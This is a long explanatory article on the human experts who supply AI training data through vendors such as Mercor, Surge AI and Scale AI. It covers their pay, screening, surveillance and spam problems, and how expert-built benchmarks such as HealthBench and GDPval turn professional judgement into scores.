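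Even the figure of 30,000 contributors is somewhat doubtful. Contrary Research gives the same number for October 2025, when Mercor was paying out about $1.5 million a day, so either the average contributor's earnings have more than doubled since then or the headcount is out of date. The figure for daily payments looks right, since Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year in June 2026, and two-thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day.

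A client looking for anaesthetists needs to know how many have passed the checks and would accept the work this week, and neither total helps much with that.

### Working for "the client"

Contributors often don't know whose model they are training, and those who find out aren't allowed to tell anyone, even colleagues on the same project. Under one Mercor agreement, they can describe their work only in phrases such as "providing expertise" in a field for "a top AI lab". Projects already have code names, but some contributors are so afraid of breaking the rules that they invent additional ones.

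This secrecy protects developers, because competitors could learn a lot from the kinds of data a developer buys. It also weakens contributors' bargaining position. Matthew McMullen, a strategy executive in the industry, told Dzieza that people who can't prove what they have done "can't demand what they're worth". A lawyer who has written 200 excellent rubrics has trouble showing another vendor why she should earn more than a newcomer. Contributors who don't know who their client is also can't warn each other about a bad one, the way Mechanical Turk's contributors did through Turkopticon.

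Mercor closely monitors the professionals it recruits. Software called Insightful records what they do on their computers during billed hours. Mercor may deduct time that the software classes as unproductive, and a few minutes without typing can trigger a message asking whether the person was working. Vendors say they need such tools to bill hours accurately and to stop people from using AI. Clients care about AI use too. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (September 2026) reported that several contractors training OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI tools.

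But the monitoring works badly when the deadlines are too tight. "Chris", a television producer, noticed that people who mentioned on Slack that they had gone over the target time were gone the next day. He began switching Insightful off to read instructions, and kept it off when a task overran, working for free. A retail specialist's target for writing a stumper fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched the software off, asked ChatGPT and Copilot for help and used another chatbot to make the result sound more human.

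If her rate were $50 an hour (an invented figure) and she had kept doing the work herself in eight hours, she would have earned $175 under the final target, or about $22 for each hour worked. The client also loses, because it paid for a professional's idea of what a model can't do and got one that came partly from a chatbot. Unpaid overtime also makes tasks look quicker than they are, which could lead managers to set the next target even lower.

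Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed about Mercor said that pay fell and demands rose as projects went on. The clearest example was a project for Meta in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour. Mercor had told them the work would last until the end of the year, but ended it in early November 2025, citing "scope changes". Thousands of them were then invited to a new project at $16 an hour, which turned out to be the same job. Mercor said the new project offered steadier work and a higher limit on hours, but a person who had worked 40 hours a week would need to work 52.5 to earn as much as before.

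The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. One supervisor wrote on Slack that Mercor would not recruit from those states but would let people already on the project continue. The minimum wage applies only to employees, and several contributors have sued Mercor over whether they are employees.

Contributors also complained about their managers, many of whom were recent graduates. Chris said that managers could answer a careful request for guidance with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, captioned "Use your judgment". That is little help to someone who expects to lose the work if the client disagrees, even if a client who hires a television producer presumably wants a producer's judgement.

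Heidi Hagberg, a spokesperson for Mercor, replied that project work "can extend, pause, or end at any time" as clients' needs change. She said many of the complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. Her reply resembles what Amazon's defenders said about Mechanical Turk, and it describes the contract fairly. It doesn't explain why the same work should pay 24% less, or why people who supposedly choose their own hours should have to answer messages on a Sunday night.

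Dzieza's interviews can't show how common these experiences are, because people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a journalist and some of his interviewees worked mainly for other vendors. Several interviewees also spoke well of the work. Early recruits said that Mercor paid better than its competitors and gave them human supervisors they could ask for help. A playwright was earning $10,000 a month. Futurism, citing Wall Street Journal interviews, reports that video editor Katie Williams had spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor and joked with friends that she was training AI to take her job.

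### Who pays for the flexibility

According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), these contributors include both laid-off workers and people with full-time jobs who do the work in their spare time. They sign much the same terms, but losing a project affects them very differently. A salaried lawyer loses some extra income and gets her evenings back, while Katya lost income she had been counting on to rent a flat.

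Suppose a client hires 50 chemists for 20 hours a week at $85 an hour, then pauses for three weeks to see whether their data has helped. If the chemists had guaranteed hours, the client or Mercor would owe them $255,000 in wages for the pause. Under project contracts, neither pays anything and each chemist earns $5,100 less. The chemists therefore bear the financial risk of the client's uncertainty about whether it will need more data.

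A high hourly rate partly compensates for this. Someone who gets 30 hours a week at $85, but for only 20 weeks of the year, earns $51,000. A steady 40-hour job at about $24.50 an hour would pay the same. The comparison makes the project work look better than it is, because the steady job may come with sick pay and holidays, and because people can't fully use the other 32 weeks if they have to be ready when a task appears. Katya described colleagues dropping everything to jump on new tasks "like piranhas".

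Mercor has little reason to limit how many people are waiting for work. An AI interview costs it almost nothing, and it doesn't pay people who are idle. A large reserve lets it fill orders quickly, which is what clients want, but each extra person leaves fewer hours for the others.

A vendor could take on some of this risk more cheaply than its contributors can, because its many clients don't all pause at once. If Mercor paid the 50 chemists a fifth of their normal earnings during the three-week pause, each would get $340 a week, for a total of $51,000. That would add about 7% to the wage bill for the preceding nine weeks of full work. Mercor would have to raise its prices or accept a lower margin, and the client could switch to a vendor that doesn't offer contributors pay during pauses.

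## Surge AI and Scale AI: buying finished data

Surge AI and Scale AI run managed services and charge for finished data, whereas Mercor charges for people's hours. The client writes a specification, and the vendor recruits contributors, trains them, assigns the tasks, reviews the answers and delivers a file. For the nurses judging wound-care advice, the specification might cover how many comparisons the client needs, what makes an answer unsafe and how many mistakes the client will accept.

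Edwin Chen founded Surge in 2020 after a decade of AI work at companies including Google, Facebook and Twitter. In his launch announcement, *Surge* (2020), Chen complained that labelled data had always taken months to arrive from backlogged teams. He offered "MTurk 2.0", with "an elite workforce you can trust". Surge appeals to clients partly because they no longer have to manage people. In a testimonial on Surge AI's *Stellar Data*, one client says that after 18 months of trying other vendors, its engineers were spending half their time managing contractors. The client says Surge then redesigned the collection and doubled the supply of good data in two weeks.

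Buying finished data is expensive. Contrary Research reports that Surge charges 1.5 to 10 times as much as competitors, and that Meta spent $150 million with it in 2024. Surge's revenue that year was $1.2 billion, compared with $870 million for Scale. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports that OpenAI began phasing out its work with Scale in June 2025, days after Meta invested in the company.

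### Getting in and staying in

Surge recruits through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation, whose website doesn't mention Surge. Contrary Research puts the pool at more than a million people in 50 countries. Applicants take a Starter Assessment of about an hour, with tasks like those on the platform. According to DataAnnotation's *Beyond Body Shops* (2025), the assessment tests whether people can do the work, not what is on their CV, and nobody can take it twice. Those who pass can take further tests of one to two hours in subjects such as coding, chemistry or law, which give them access to better-paid projects. In December 2025 general work started at $20 an hour and professional work at $50. By August 2026 DataAnnotation was advertising $25 to $50 for general work and $75 to $150 for specialists.

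Allowing only one attempt keeps out more unqualified people than allowing three retakes, as Mercor does. A candidate with a 20% chance of passing each attempt gets in 20% of the time with one attempt and 59% of the time with four. But a single attempt also permanently excludes one in ten good candidates who have a 90% chance of passing, while four attempts would exclude only one in 10,000.

Surge then tracks people's work with hidden quizzes, manual review and software that predicts who will do well. Chen described the approach in the Lenny's Newsletter podcast episode *The 100-person AI lab that became Anthropic and Google's secret weapon*. According to *Edwin Chen on AI Data Quality*, a set of notes on the interview, Surge borrows from search engines by removing the worst work, such as spam, and then looking for the best. It collects thousands of signals on each person and task, including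 typing patterns, speed and whether a model improved after training on that person's answers. Model improvement is the signal closest to what clients want, but it must be very hard to measure for one person because their few hundred answers are a tiny part of the training data.

Scale's platform for language-model work is Outlier. The company's entry requirements have varied widely. Scale AI's *PhD Data Partner Contract* advert required a completed doctorate and offered $50 an hour. Another of its adverts, for writers and fact-checkers, offered pay from $17.47 an hour and described the listed qualifications as "not must-have". In The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, contributors described repeated, unpaid AI interviews to qualify for some projects.

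On Outlier, software predicts how well each contributor will perform on a project from their background and earlier work. A computer science graduate might start by evaluating simple code and move on to harder projects after doing well. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) also describes three levels of review. At the first, AI agents check each answer against the project's rules, and human experts handle the difficult cases. At the second, software examines the whole data set for gaps and repetition, because a model learns very little from a thousand correct answers to nearly the same question. The third level checks for gibberish, AI-written text and suspicious behaviour by contributors.

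Extra layers of review help only if they catch mistakes that earlier layers missed. If 10% of answers are wrong and two reviewers each independently catch 80% of the errors, 0.4% of the answers remain wrong. If the second reviewer misses the same errors as the first, 2% remain wrong. Scale tunes its AI reviewers to judge as its human experts do, which may lead both to miss the same errors.

Scale says the labs it works with accept 97% of its data on the first pass. This rate measures the labs' satisfaction better than the data's accuracy. Clients on Prolific approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, and a developer can take a long time to notice a problem with a model. In another interview, *CEO of Surge AI Edwin Chen on Why Frontier Labs Are Diverging*, Chen described a lab whose models got worse for six to twelve months without anyone knowing.

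### Credentials or measured work

Chen explains his idea of quality with a poem. A vendor can check that a poem about the moon has eight lines and contains the word "moon", and still deliver thousands of dull poems. He wants people who can write surprising and moving poems, and he doesn't think a degree identifies them. DataAnnotation makes the same argument about degrees in other fields, saying that some computer science PhDs write mediocre code and that a chemist with ten years in industry may produce better training data than one with an elite doctorate who has never worked outside a university.

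He also distrusts agreement between contributors as a measure of quality in difficult work, citing poetry and mathematics in Weights & Biases' *The startup powering the data behind AGI*. If nine contributors prefer a greeting-card rhyme and a poet prefers something stranger, an agreement check would mark the poet as wrong. The argument is weaker for mathematics, because competent people should agree on whether a proof is valid. Still, a majority of weak mathematicians could easily miss a subtle gap.

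Performance is hard to measure mainly because the person measuring it has to be qualified. A hidden quiz on heart disease needs an answer key, which a layperson can't write. If the reviewers aren't experts, the software will learn to promote people who impress non-experts. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody, of Mercor, says academic tests were disconnected from what clients cared about, such as a diagnosis or a legal draft, so Mercor asked legal, medical and finance experts how to measure success in their fields.

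Measuring a contributor's accuracy also takes many questions. Suppose a vendor keeps anyone who gets at least 18 of 20 hidden questions right. A contributor who is right 80% of the time has a 21% chance of being kept, and one who is right 90% of the time has a 32% chance of being dropped. With 200 questions and a pass mark of 171, both chances fall below 4%, but paying specialists to write 200 reliable questions about cardiology would be expensive. A credential gives the vendor a cheap first estimate of accuracy, which it can revise as it sees more of the contributor's work.

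In practice, the two sides differ less than they claim in their marketing. DataAnnotation requires credentials for projects in law, finance and medicine, and Surge advertises its doctors, Harvard professors and Fields medallists. Mercor interviews people who already have impressive CVs.

There is little public evidence to settle the argument. A good test would give the same tasks to credentialed professionals and to high scorers without credentials, and have outside experts grade the results without knowing who did what, but no such comparison seems to be public. Surge's most concrete evidence is its 2022 review of GoEmotions, a Google data set of Reddit posts labelled by emotion. Google had sent the posts to workers in India, and Surge's staff judged 30% of the labels to be severely wrong. For example, the workers had labelled "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" as love. People can read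 a language well and still misunderstand it, and Surge's staff did better because they knew American internet culture. Simply filtering workers by country might have prevented many of the errors. Surge sells data labelling, so it had an interest in finding a high error rate.

Surge's higher prices are indirect evidence that its data is better. Most of its clients also buy from rivals and can compare the data, so they presumably see some benefit in paying more. But they don't publish those comparisons, and they may be paying partly for speed and convenience.

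### Spam in work for Google

Specialists in Scale's "Bulba Experts" programme were supposed to help train Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what internal Scale documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning copied from ChatGPT. Inc. magazine reported on the documents in 2025, and Landymore summarises its report for Futurism in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

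A former manager at Remotasks, another Scale platform, told Inc. that clients required certain degrees but nobody checked whether contributors had them. The manager recalled that the team that assigned people once "dumped 800 spammers" into a single group. Many spammers were still paid, and some whom Scale removed returned using a VPN. Contributors submitted so much AI-written work that Scale advised supervisors to check it with ZeroGPT, a tool for detecting ChatGPT use.

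Memos also told staff to reject or remove contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. This shut out honest experts there and made accounts registered elsewhere more valuable. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in American and European accounts, whose owners hire people in other countries to do the work and split the pay with them. A client who asked for American lawyers could therefore get work that someone else did through an American lawyer's account.

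A Scale spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The safeguards could have worked even if the former workers are right, because the workers describe what contributors submitted rather than what Scale delivered. Landymore wonders whether some of the gibberish ended up in Google's models, but nothing in the account shows that it did. Google, as the client, is in the best position to know, but it hasn't published an analysis of the data it received.

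Some contributors were also removed by mistake. Business Insider found 85 Scale documents that anyone with a link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that some of these documents labelled contributors "high quality" or "cheating", and that other contributors had been "mistakenly banned".

Recruiting real experts also doesn't guarantee that they do the work. The sociologist Antonio Casilli cites an investigation by Africa Uncensored, which found that thousands of highly credentialed recruits sat idle for months while others kept working for minimal pay. In *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, Casilli calls their recruitment window dressing to attract investors. Idle workers alone can't prove that this was Scale's motive, because a vendor that recruited too many people would also leave them idle.

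### Why bad work can pay

Scale built its business on gig workers, many of them paid by the task, as Perrigo (2025) describes in *Meta's $15 Billion Scale Deal Could Leave Gig Workers Behind*. Paying by the task rewards speed, and without good checks it can reward cheating much more than honest work.

If a task pays $10 and needs an hour of careful work, an honest expert earns $10 an hour. A spammer who submits junk every three minutes can submit 20 tasks in that hour and earn $100 even if reviewers catch half of them. Reviewers would have to catch 95% of the junk to bring the spammer's earnings down to $10.

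Banning spammers doesn't help if they can come back immediately. With a 50% chance of detection on each task, an account lasts for two tasks on average, one of which pays, so it still brings in $10 for six minutes' work. If opening a new account meant passing an hour-long test, the same $10 would take 66 minutes, and the spammer would earn about $9.10 an hour, slightly less than the honest expert. An identity check that kept banned people from opening new accounts would stop the spammer unless they bought somebody else's account.

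Weak entry checks also overwhelm the reviewers. At the same hypothetical rate, 800 spammers would submit 16,000 tasks an hour. If each task took ten minutes to review, Scale would need about 2,700 reviewers for the spam alone.

Paying by the hour removes the incentive to rush but creates one to work slowly, so vendors want to monitor people's computers. Scale's contributors told The Guardian that they were under constant surveillance by Hubstaff, which could take screenshots of the websites they visited. A source at Scale said the company used it to pay people accurately and not to "actively monitor" them.

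### A vendor's contributors and direct hires in 47 languages

A client can check a vendor's work by hiring some people itself. Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), at Meta, did so for *MENLO*, a set of 6,423 prompts in 47 language varieties, each with two chatbot answers. Contributors graded the answers from 1 to 5 on fluency, tone, local tone or local factual accuracy. A vendor supplied three people per variety, and the researchers hired one expert directly for 43 of the varieties. (The paper also counts more than 400 annotators for each of the four qualities, so three may be the number who graded any one answer.)

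| | Vendor's contributors | Directly hired experts |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Identity and location checks, language certificate from the vendor | Initial screening, 30-minute language interview |
| Training | Video, documents and practice quizzes from the vendor | Live sessions with the researchers |
| Tests | Qualification quiz, then the researchers' tests | The researchers' tests |
| Pass mark on the researchers' tests | 80% | 80% |
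| Contact with the researchers | One session a week | Two or three sessions a week |

The researchers' tests used English examples, so they measured whether someone understood the instructions, not how well they knew Thai or Swahili. To judge language ability, the researchers had to rely on the interview and the vendor's certificate.

Agreement was high, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84. Alpha is similar to kappa but works for any number of people:

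alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 0.84 means that people disagreed 16% as much as they would have by chance. It covers annotators overall, so it doesn't measure how closely the vendor's contributors agreed with the experts. Alpha can also be this high when annotators often disagree about exact grades. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the same alpha with human annotators but gave the correct grade only 38% of the time.

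The experts mattered because their grades could be compared with the vendor's. Whitehouse and colleagues report that the comparison exposed severe errors and blind spots, which checking agreement within one group can miss. When the researchers later tested AI judges, they treated the expert's grade as correct wherever they had one. The experts also commented on the guidelines and on patterns in the models' answers. A client who receives only a finished file would probably never hear those comments.

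Some of the early disagreement was the researchers' own fault. In a pilot, they graded answers in five languages they spoke, but couldn't agree reliably on local tone. They then rewrote the prompts and guidelines and built a better grading tool. The share of paired grades within one point of each other rose from 75% to 84%, although it fell from 79% to 71% in Italian. A client that gets inconsistent data may therefore need to fix its specification before looking for a new vendor.

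*MENLO* also gives a reason for caution about AI reviewers like Scale's. After Whitehouse and colleagues trained a small model to write more natural answers, their AI judge rated the improvement at 0.86 points in ten languages, while human raters put it at only 0.36.

### What developers disclose

The *MENLO* paper describes screening in detail but refers to the supplier only as "the external vendor". Developers publish even less about the people who provide feedback for their main models. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents of six model families for answers to ten questions about how developers choose their models' goals and collect human feedback. The families were OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

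AI companies were at first fairly open about how they collected human feedback. OpenAI reported in its 2022 InstructGPT paper that it had hired about 40 contributors through Upwork and Scale AI, and that 53% were in Southeast Asia, 17% were in the US, and three-quarters were under 35. The same year, Anthropic described its American contributors from Mechanical Turk and Upwork and published about 160,000 of their comparisons. Meta reported collecting about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 and described some of its tests for contributors, but did not say how many people it used or who they were.

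Later documents contain much less. In a survey of documents up to August 2025, Chalkidis found no further information on contributors for GPT-4 or its successors. For Claude 3 in 2024, Anthropic wrote only that it worked with "several data work platforms" and listed the kinds of tasks, and it made a similar statement for Claude 4 in 2025. Without the platforms' names, a reader can't look up how the contributors qualified or what they earn. The Gemma and Qwen documents don't describe how the companies hired contributors.

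Chalkidis calls this "labor obfuscation", because it hides work that the models depend on. He also considers more innocent explanations. Developers may have little new to report about their methods, or may prefer to describe new abilities. They also rely more on feedback from models, and could easily show how much this explains by publishing the share of feedback that still comes from people.

Vendors also disclose little about their work. According to Contrary Research, Surge said in 2023 that it was secretive because its clients demanded confidentiality, and Chen said in 2025 that the company had been too busy to discuss its work.

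## HealthBench and GDPval: turning professional judgement into scores

Developers reveal more about the professionals behind their public tests than about the people who produce their training data. OpenAI has described two such groups in some detail. Physicians wrote the grading criteria for HealthBench, a test of health advice released in May 2025, and a model uses those criteria to grade the answers. Professionals from 44 occupations supplied the tasks for GDPval, a test of office work announced that September, and experienced professionals compare the finished work.

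### The physicians and their criteria

HealthBench consists of 5,000 simulated health conversations, each ending with a message from a patient or clinician that the model under test has to answer. HLTH (2025) reports that OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries, who covered 26 specialties and 49 languages.

Each conversation has its own rubric. *Dissecting HealthBench*, an analysis of the diseases and patients in the test, counts 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a UK government version of the test, reports that 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% concern accuracy. The rest cover awareness of context, clear communication and following instructions. Physicians also agreed on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, and 3,671 conversations include at least one of them.

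Nigam Shah of Stanford, who works on a different set of medical tests for AI, called physician-written criteria "a very good way to do such evaluations" in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

### Points and penalties

A criterion can carry anything from −10 to +10 points. The score for an answer is

score = points earned, including penalties / total positive points available

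Suppose a physician writes three criteria for a question about chest pain: +10 for advice to call an ambulance, +5 for explaining what to do while waiting, and −8 for recommending an unsafe dose of a drug. An answer that advises calling an ambulance but also recommends the unsafe dose gets

(10 − 8) / (10 + 5) = 2/15, or about 0.13

An answer that only explains what to do while waiting scores 5/15, or 0.33, so it ranks above the first answer even though it never mentions an ambulance. If the penalty were 4 instead of 8, the first answer would score 0.40 and the order would reverse. The physician has to choose the size of the penalty before seeing either answer.

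Penalties count in the numerator only, so a bad answer can score below zero. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from HealthBench Hard, the 1,000 conversations that models find most difficult. A clinician asks about a haemophilia patient with continued bleeding and falling blood pressure. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. The answer mentioned fluids but gave no dose and no advice to call for help. That last omission meant it missed 10 points and had another 10 deducted, so it scored (7 − 10)/25, or −0.12.

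A model's HealthBench score depends partly on how negative scores are handled. Inspect Evals keeps them for individual answers and changes a negative result to zero only in the final average. Ravichandran and colleagues print a formula that changes each negative score to zero before averaging. If one answer scores 1 and another −0.5, the average is 0.25 under the first rule and 0.5 under the second. The researchers work for Synduct and report that its medical assistant scored 0.68 on HealthBench Hard, compared with a published 0.46 for GPT-5. If they applied the formula as printed, some of that lead could come from how they handled negative scores.

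### Reusing an hour of a physician's time

Suppose a physician spends an hour writing a rubric. A developer who tests 50 versions of a model, with 20 answers from each, can use it to grade 1,000 answers, and reinforcement learning could use the same rubric many thousands of times. If the physician had to read each answer instead, at five minutes apiece, the 1,000 answers would take 83 hours, and the next model's answers would take more time. Other developers can also use the rubric once it is public. The physician is usually paid for the hour, however often developers use the rubric.

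But the physician can penalise only the mistakes they think of during that hour. If a model invents a dangerous home remedy that no criterion covers, the answer can still get full marks. Scoring separate points also doesn't measure how well an answer works as a whole. If a long reply doesn't say to call an ambulance until the second page, it might still earn the points for that advice, even though a frightened patient might not read that far. This may partly explain why the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* did so much better at comparing documents than at scoring them by rubric.

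Length is a particular problem because many criteria reward completeness, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of healthcare tests, explains that OpenAI's successor test, HealthBench Professional, therefore adjusts scores for length. Reusing a rubric also repeats any mistake in it.

### How often physicians agree

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, even when someone else wrote the criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 such judgements by 186 of the physicians, covering the 34 shared criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, two people guessing at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Corrected for chance, agreement (kappa) is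 a little under 0.4.

OpenAI's automated grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Its macro F1 score, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 0.709. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. A grader that marked every criterion as met would be right 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

Recruiting better physicians would have helped very little here. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained 2.4% of the variation in their marks, the choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

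Missing information or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement among physicians, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding the missing details might therefore be a cheaper fix than stricter screening, though this factor explained only about 3% of the variation. Physicians agreed on clearly good or bad answers but split on borderline ones. This makes it harder for a developer to choose between two strong models, whose answers may differ only in borderline ways.

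Agreement can be much higher with clearer cases. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, two board-certified physicians checked 197 HealthBench items after the researchers discarded five with conflicting rubrics. The physicians' kappa was 0.897, and GPT-4.1 matched their final verdict on 95.9% of the items.

Scores from different set-ups may not be comparable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.02 on HealthBench Hard in OpenAI's results, but 0.205 when Inspect Evals ran it on 250 of the conversations with a cheaper grader, GPT-4o mini. On the shared criteria, the model did worse in the Inspect Evals set-up, with an error rate of 21.8% instead of 12%. The grader, the sample and the settings could all have contributed, but ordinary sampling error is much too small to explain the gap on HealthBench Hard.

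### Testing the automated graders

In June 2026, Peng, Qi and colleagues published a broader test of AI judges, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* They gave 18 models a long research report or the log of a coding agent's work, along with one criterion, and asked whether the work met it.

To score the judges, the researchers needed reliable human answers to all 2,458 questions. They asked several professional annotation teams to label a pilot set in each field and hired the most accurate team for each. Both teams scored above 90%, and the researchers then trained them on problems found in the pilot. A pilot like this means the client doesn't have to rely on credentials, because it can see how people do on the actual task. The winning teams may have scored well partly by luck, but a separate internal group also labelled every question. The two sets of labels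 matched on 90.4% of questions, with a kappa of 0.81, and the researchers rechecked the rest. The work took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per question.

The best judges did about as well as the human labellers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7 on research reports, against 94.5 for the labellers, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4 on coding, against 90.5. These scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the work met and its accuracy on criteria the work didn't meet, so a judge that always answers "yes" scores 50. But a judge that is right 95% of the time on each criterion would get all ten criteria in a rubric right only about 60% of the time, if its errors were independent.

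Some judges accepted partial evidence as complete, and some added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. Three leading models made mostly different mistakes, with an average overlap of 16% on research and 21% on coding, so combining different models would probably catch more errors than asking one model repeatedly. Repeated votes from one model stopped helping much after three to five. Checking several criteria at once was cheaper, but in coding it often lowered accuracy by ten points or more.

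The high agreement between people is also partly due to the choice of questions. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria, including any that called for a subjective preference or couldn't be checked from the evidence. Many HealthBench criteria might be harder to keep under such a rule. Borgohain and Mariathas had three models classify the wording of the shared criteria, and the models labelled about 70% as normative, meaning they call for a view on what a good answer should do. A developer can get more consistent grades by dropping such criteria, but they are often the ones that most need a physician's judgement.

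### GDPval: comparing finished work

GDPval keeps more of the expert's judgement by having professionals assess each piece of work as a whole. OpenAI began with nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Within them, it chose 44 occupations that earn the most in total wages and in which at least 60% of the work is digital. They cover fields from law to commercial property.

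Contributors needed at least four years' experience in the occupation and averaged 14. They also had to have a strong CV and pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks to the full set. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product a professional made in response, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. There are 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. The median task took a professional four hours, and the longest took 605 hours.

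OpenAI's models first screened each submission for obvious problems, such as missing files or a task that would take five minutes. The professionals could ignore the models' suggestions. A generalist then checked that the task followed the project's rules, and someone from the same occupation checked that it was realistic and that a colleague could complete it from the material provided. A third reviewer worked with the author until the task met the standard. Tasks averaged five human reviews, and none had fewer than three. Most reviewers were contributors who had written particularly good tasks.

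OpenAI based the GDPval scores on 220 tasks, which it has since published. Professionals in the relevant occupation read each request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The blinding was imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

This method takes a lot of expert time, and none of the grading can be reused for the next model. OpenAI collected three versions of each task from each model and had three people grade each version, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At more than an hour each, the comparisons take about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

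The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. Each comparison was with one professional's attempt, so a strong result doesn't mean a model equals the best people in the field. A win rate also doesn't distinguish a narrow loss from a disastrous one. When other experts re-examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of its failures as catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis. In about 23% of the ratings, they judged GPT-5's work better than the professional's.

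Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, counting a win and a tie as half an agreement, compared with 50% for coin tosses. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, but it did worse on the output of OpenAI's own stronger models and couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

The paper also works out what a given win rate might save. If a professional tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the task when the model's work isn't good enough, the expected time is

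model's time + checking time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons outright and took about 4.5 minutes per task. Checking its work took 109 minutes on average, and doing the task by hand took 404. If a professional redoes the 61% of tasks that GPT-5 didn't win, the average total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The model alone was 90 times faster than a professional, but with checking and redoing included, it saved only 11% of the time.

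Each GDPval request includes everything the model needs, and the model gets one attempt with no chance to ask questions. In a separate experiment, the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, and GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The test leaves out tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge or on talking to other people, which make up a large part of most professional jobs.

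### Mercor's tests and map

Vendors now publish their own tests. Mercor runs a family of tests called APEX (AI Productivity Index). The original covers the work of an investment banking associate, a management consultant, a lawyer at a large firm and a primary care physician. APEX-Agents tests models on long tasks across several applications in three professional services jobs, and APEX-SWE on software engineering.

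| Test | Top model, November 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| APEX | Gemini 4 Argon | 81.1% ± 2.0 |
| APEX-Agents | Gemini 4 Carbon | 84.2% ± 4.3 |
| APEX-SWE | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.6% ± 5.9 |

The margins of error are too wide to rank the top models reliably. On APEX-Agents, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 came third with 80.1%, well within the margin of error of first place.

Mercor has also tried to measure how much work such tests cover. Its paper *A benchmark map of the US economy* used a model to match the questions in 29 tests to the US Department of Labor's list of 18,797 work tasks in 923 occupations. A task counted as covered if at least five questions matched it. Only 924 tasks, about 5%, met that threshold, and they fell in 208 occupations. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Coverage is uneven even within one field,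 as the tests cover many of the tasks lawyers do but hardly any of those legal secretaries do.

The 90% is probably too high. Mercor included only tests that the best models haven't yet mastered and that require a model to do a job rather than give advice. A test of health advice such as HealthBench seems not to qualify, which may help explain why the map shows coverage for just 12 of 89 healthcare occupations. Mercor calls the results provisional and acknowledges that an incomplete list of tests makes coverage look lower than it is. It also sells the expert work needed to fill the gaps. Still, a broader list would have to add a lot of coverage to change the basic picture.

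### When models outscore the experts

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but physicians answering without AI scored only 0.13 on them, according to Inspect Evals. With help from April 2025 models, physicians scored 0.48, while the models alone scored 0.49. The low score without AI may partly reflect effort, because a busy doctor's short reply can be sound and still miss most of a rubric that rewards completeness.

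HealthBench Professional made the comparison much fairer. Its 525 cases cover consultations, documentation and medical research, and at least three physicians reviewed each one, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), who built the test for OpenAI, gave physicians in the matching specialty unlimited time and web access. GPT-5.4, running in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, still outscored them. OpenAI developed both the test and the winning model, but the model's lead can't be explained by longer answers, because scores were adjusted for length, or by physicians lacking time or web access.

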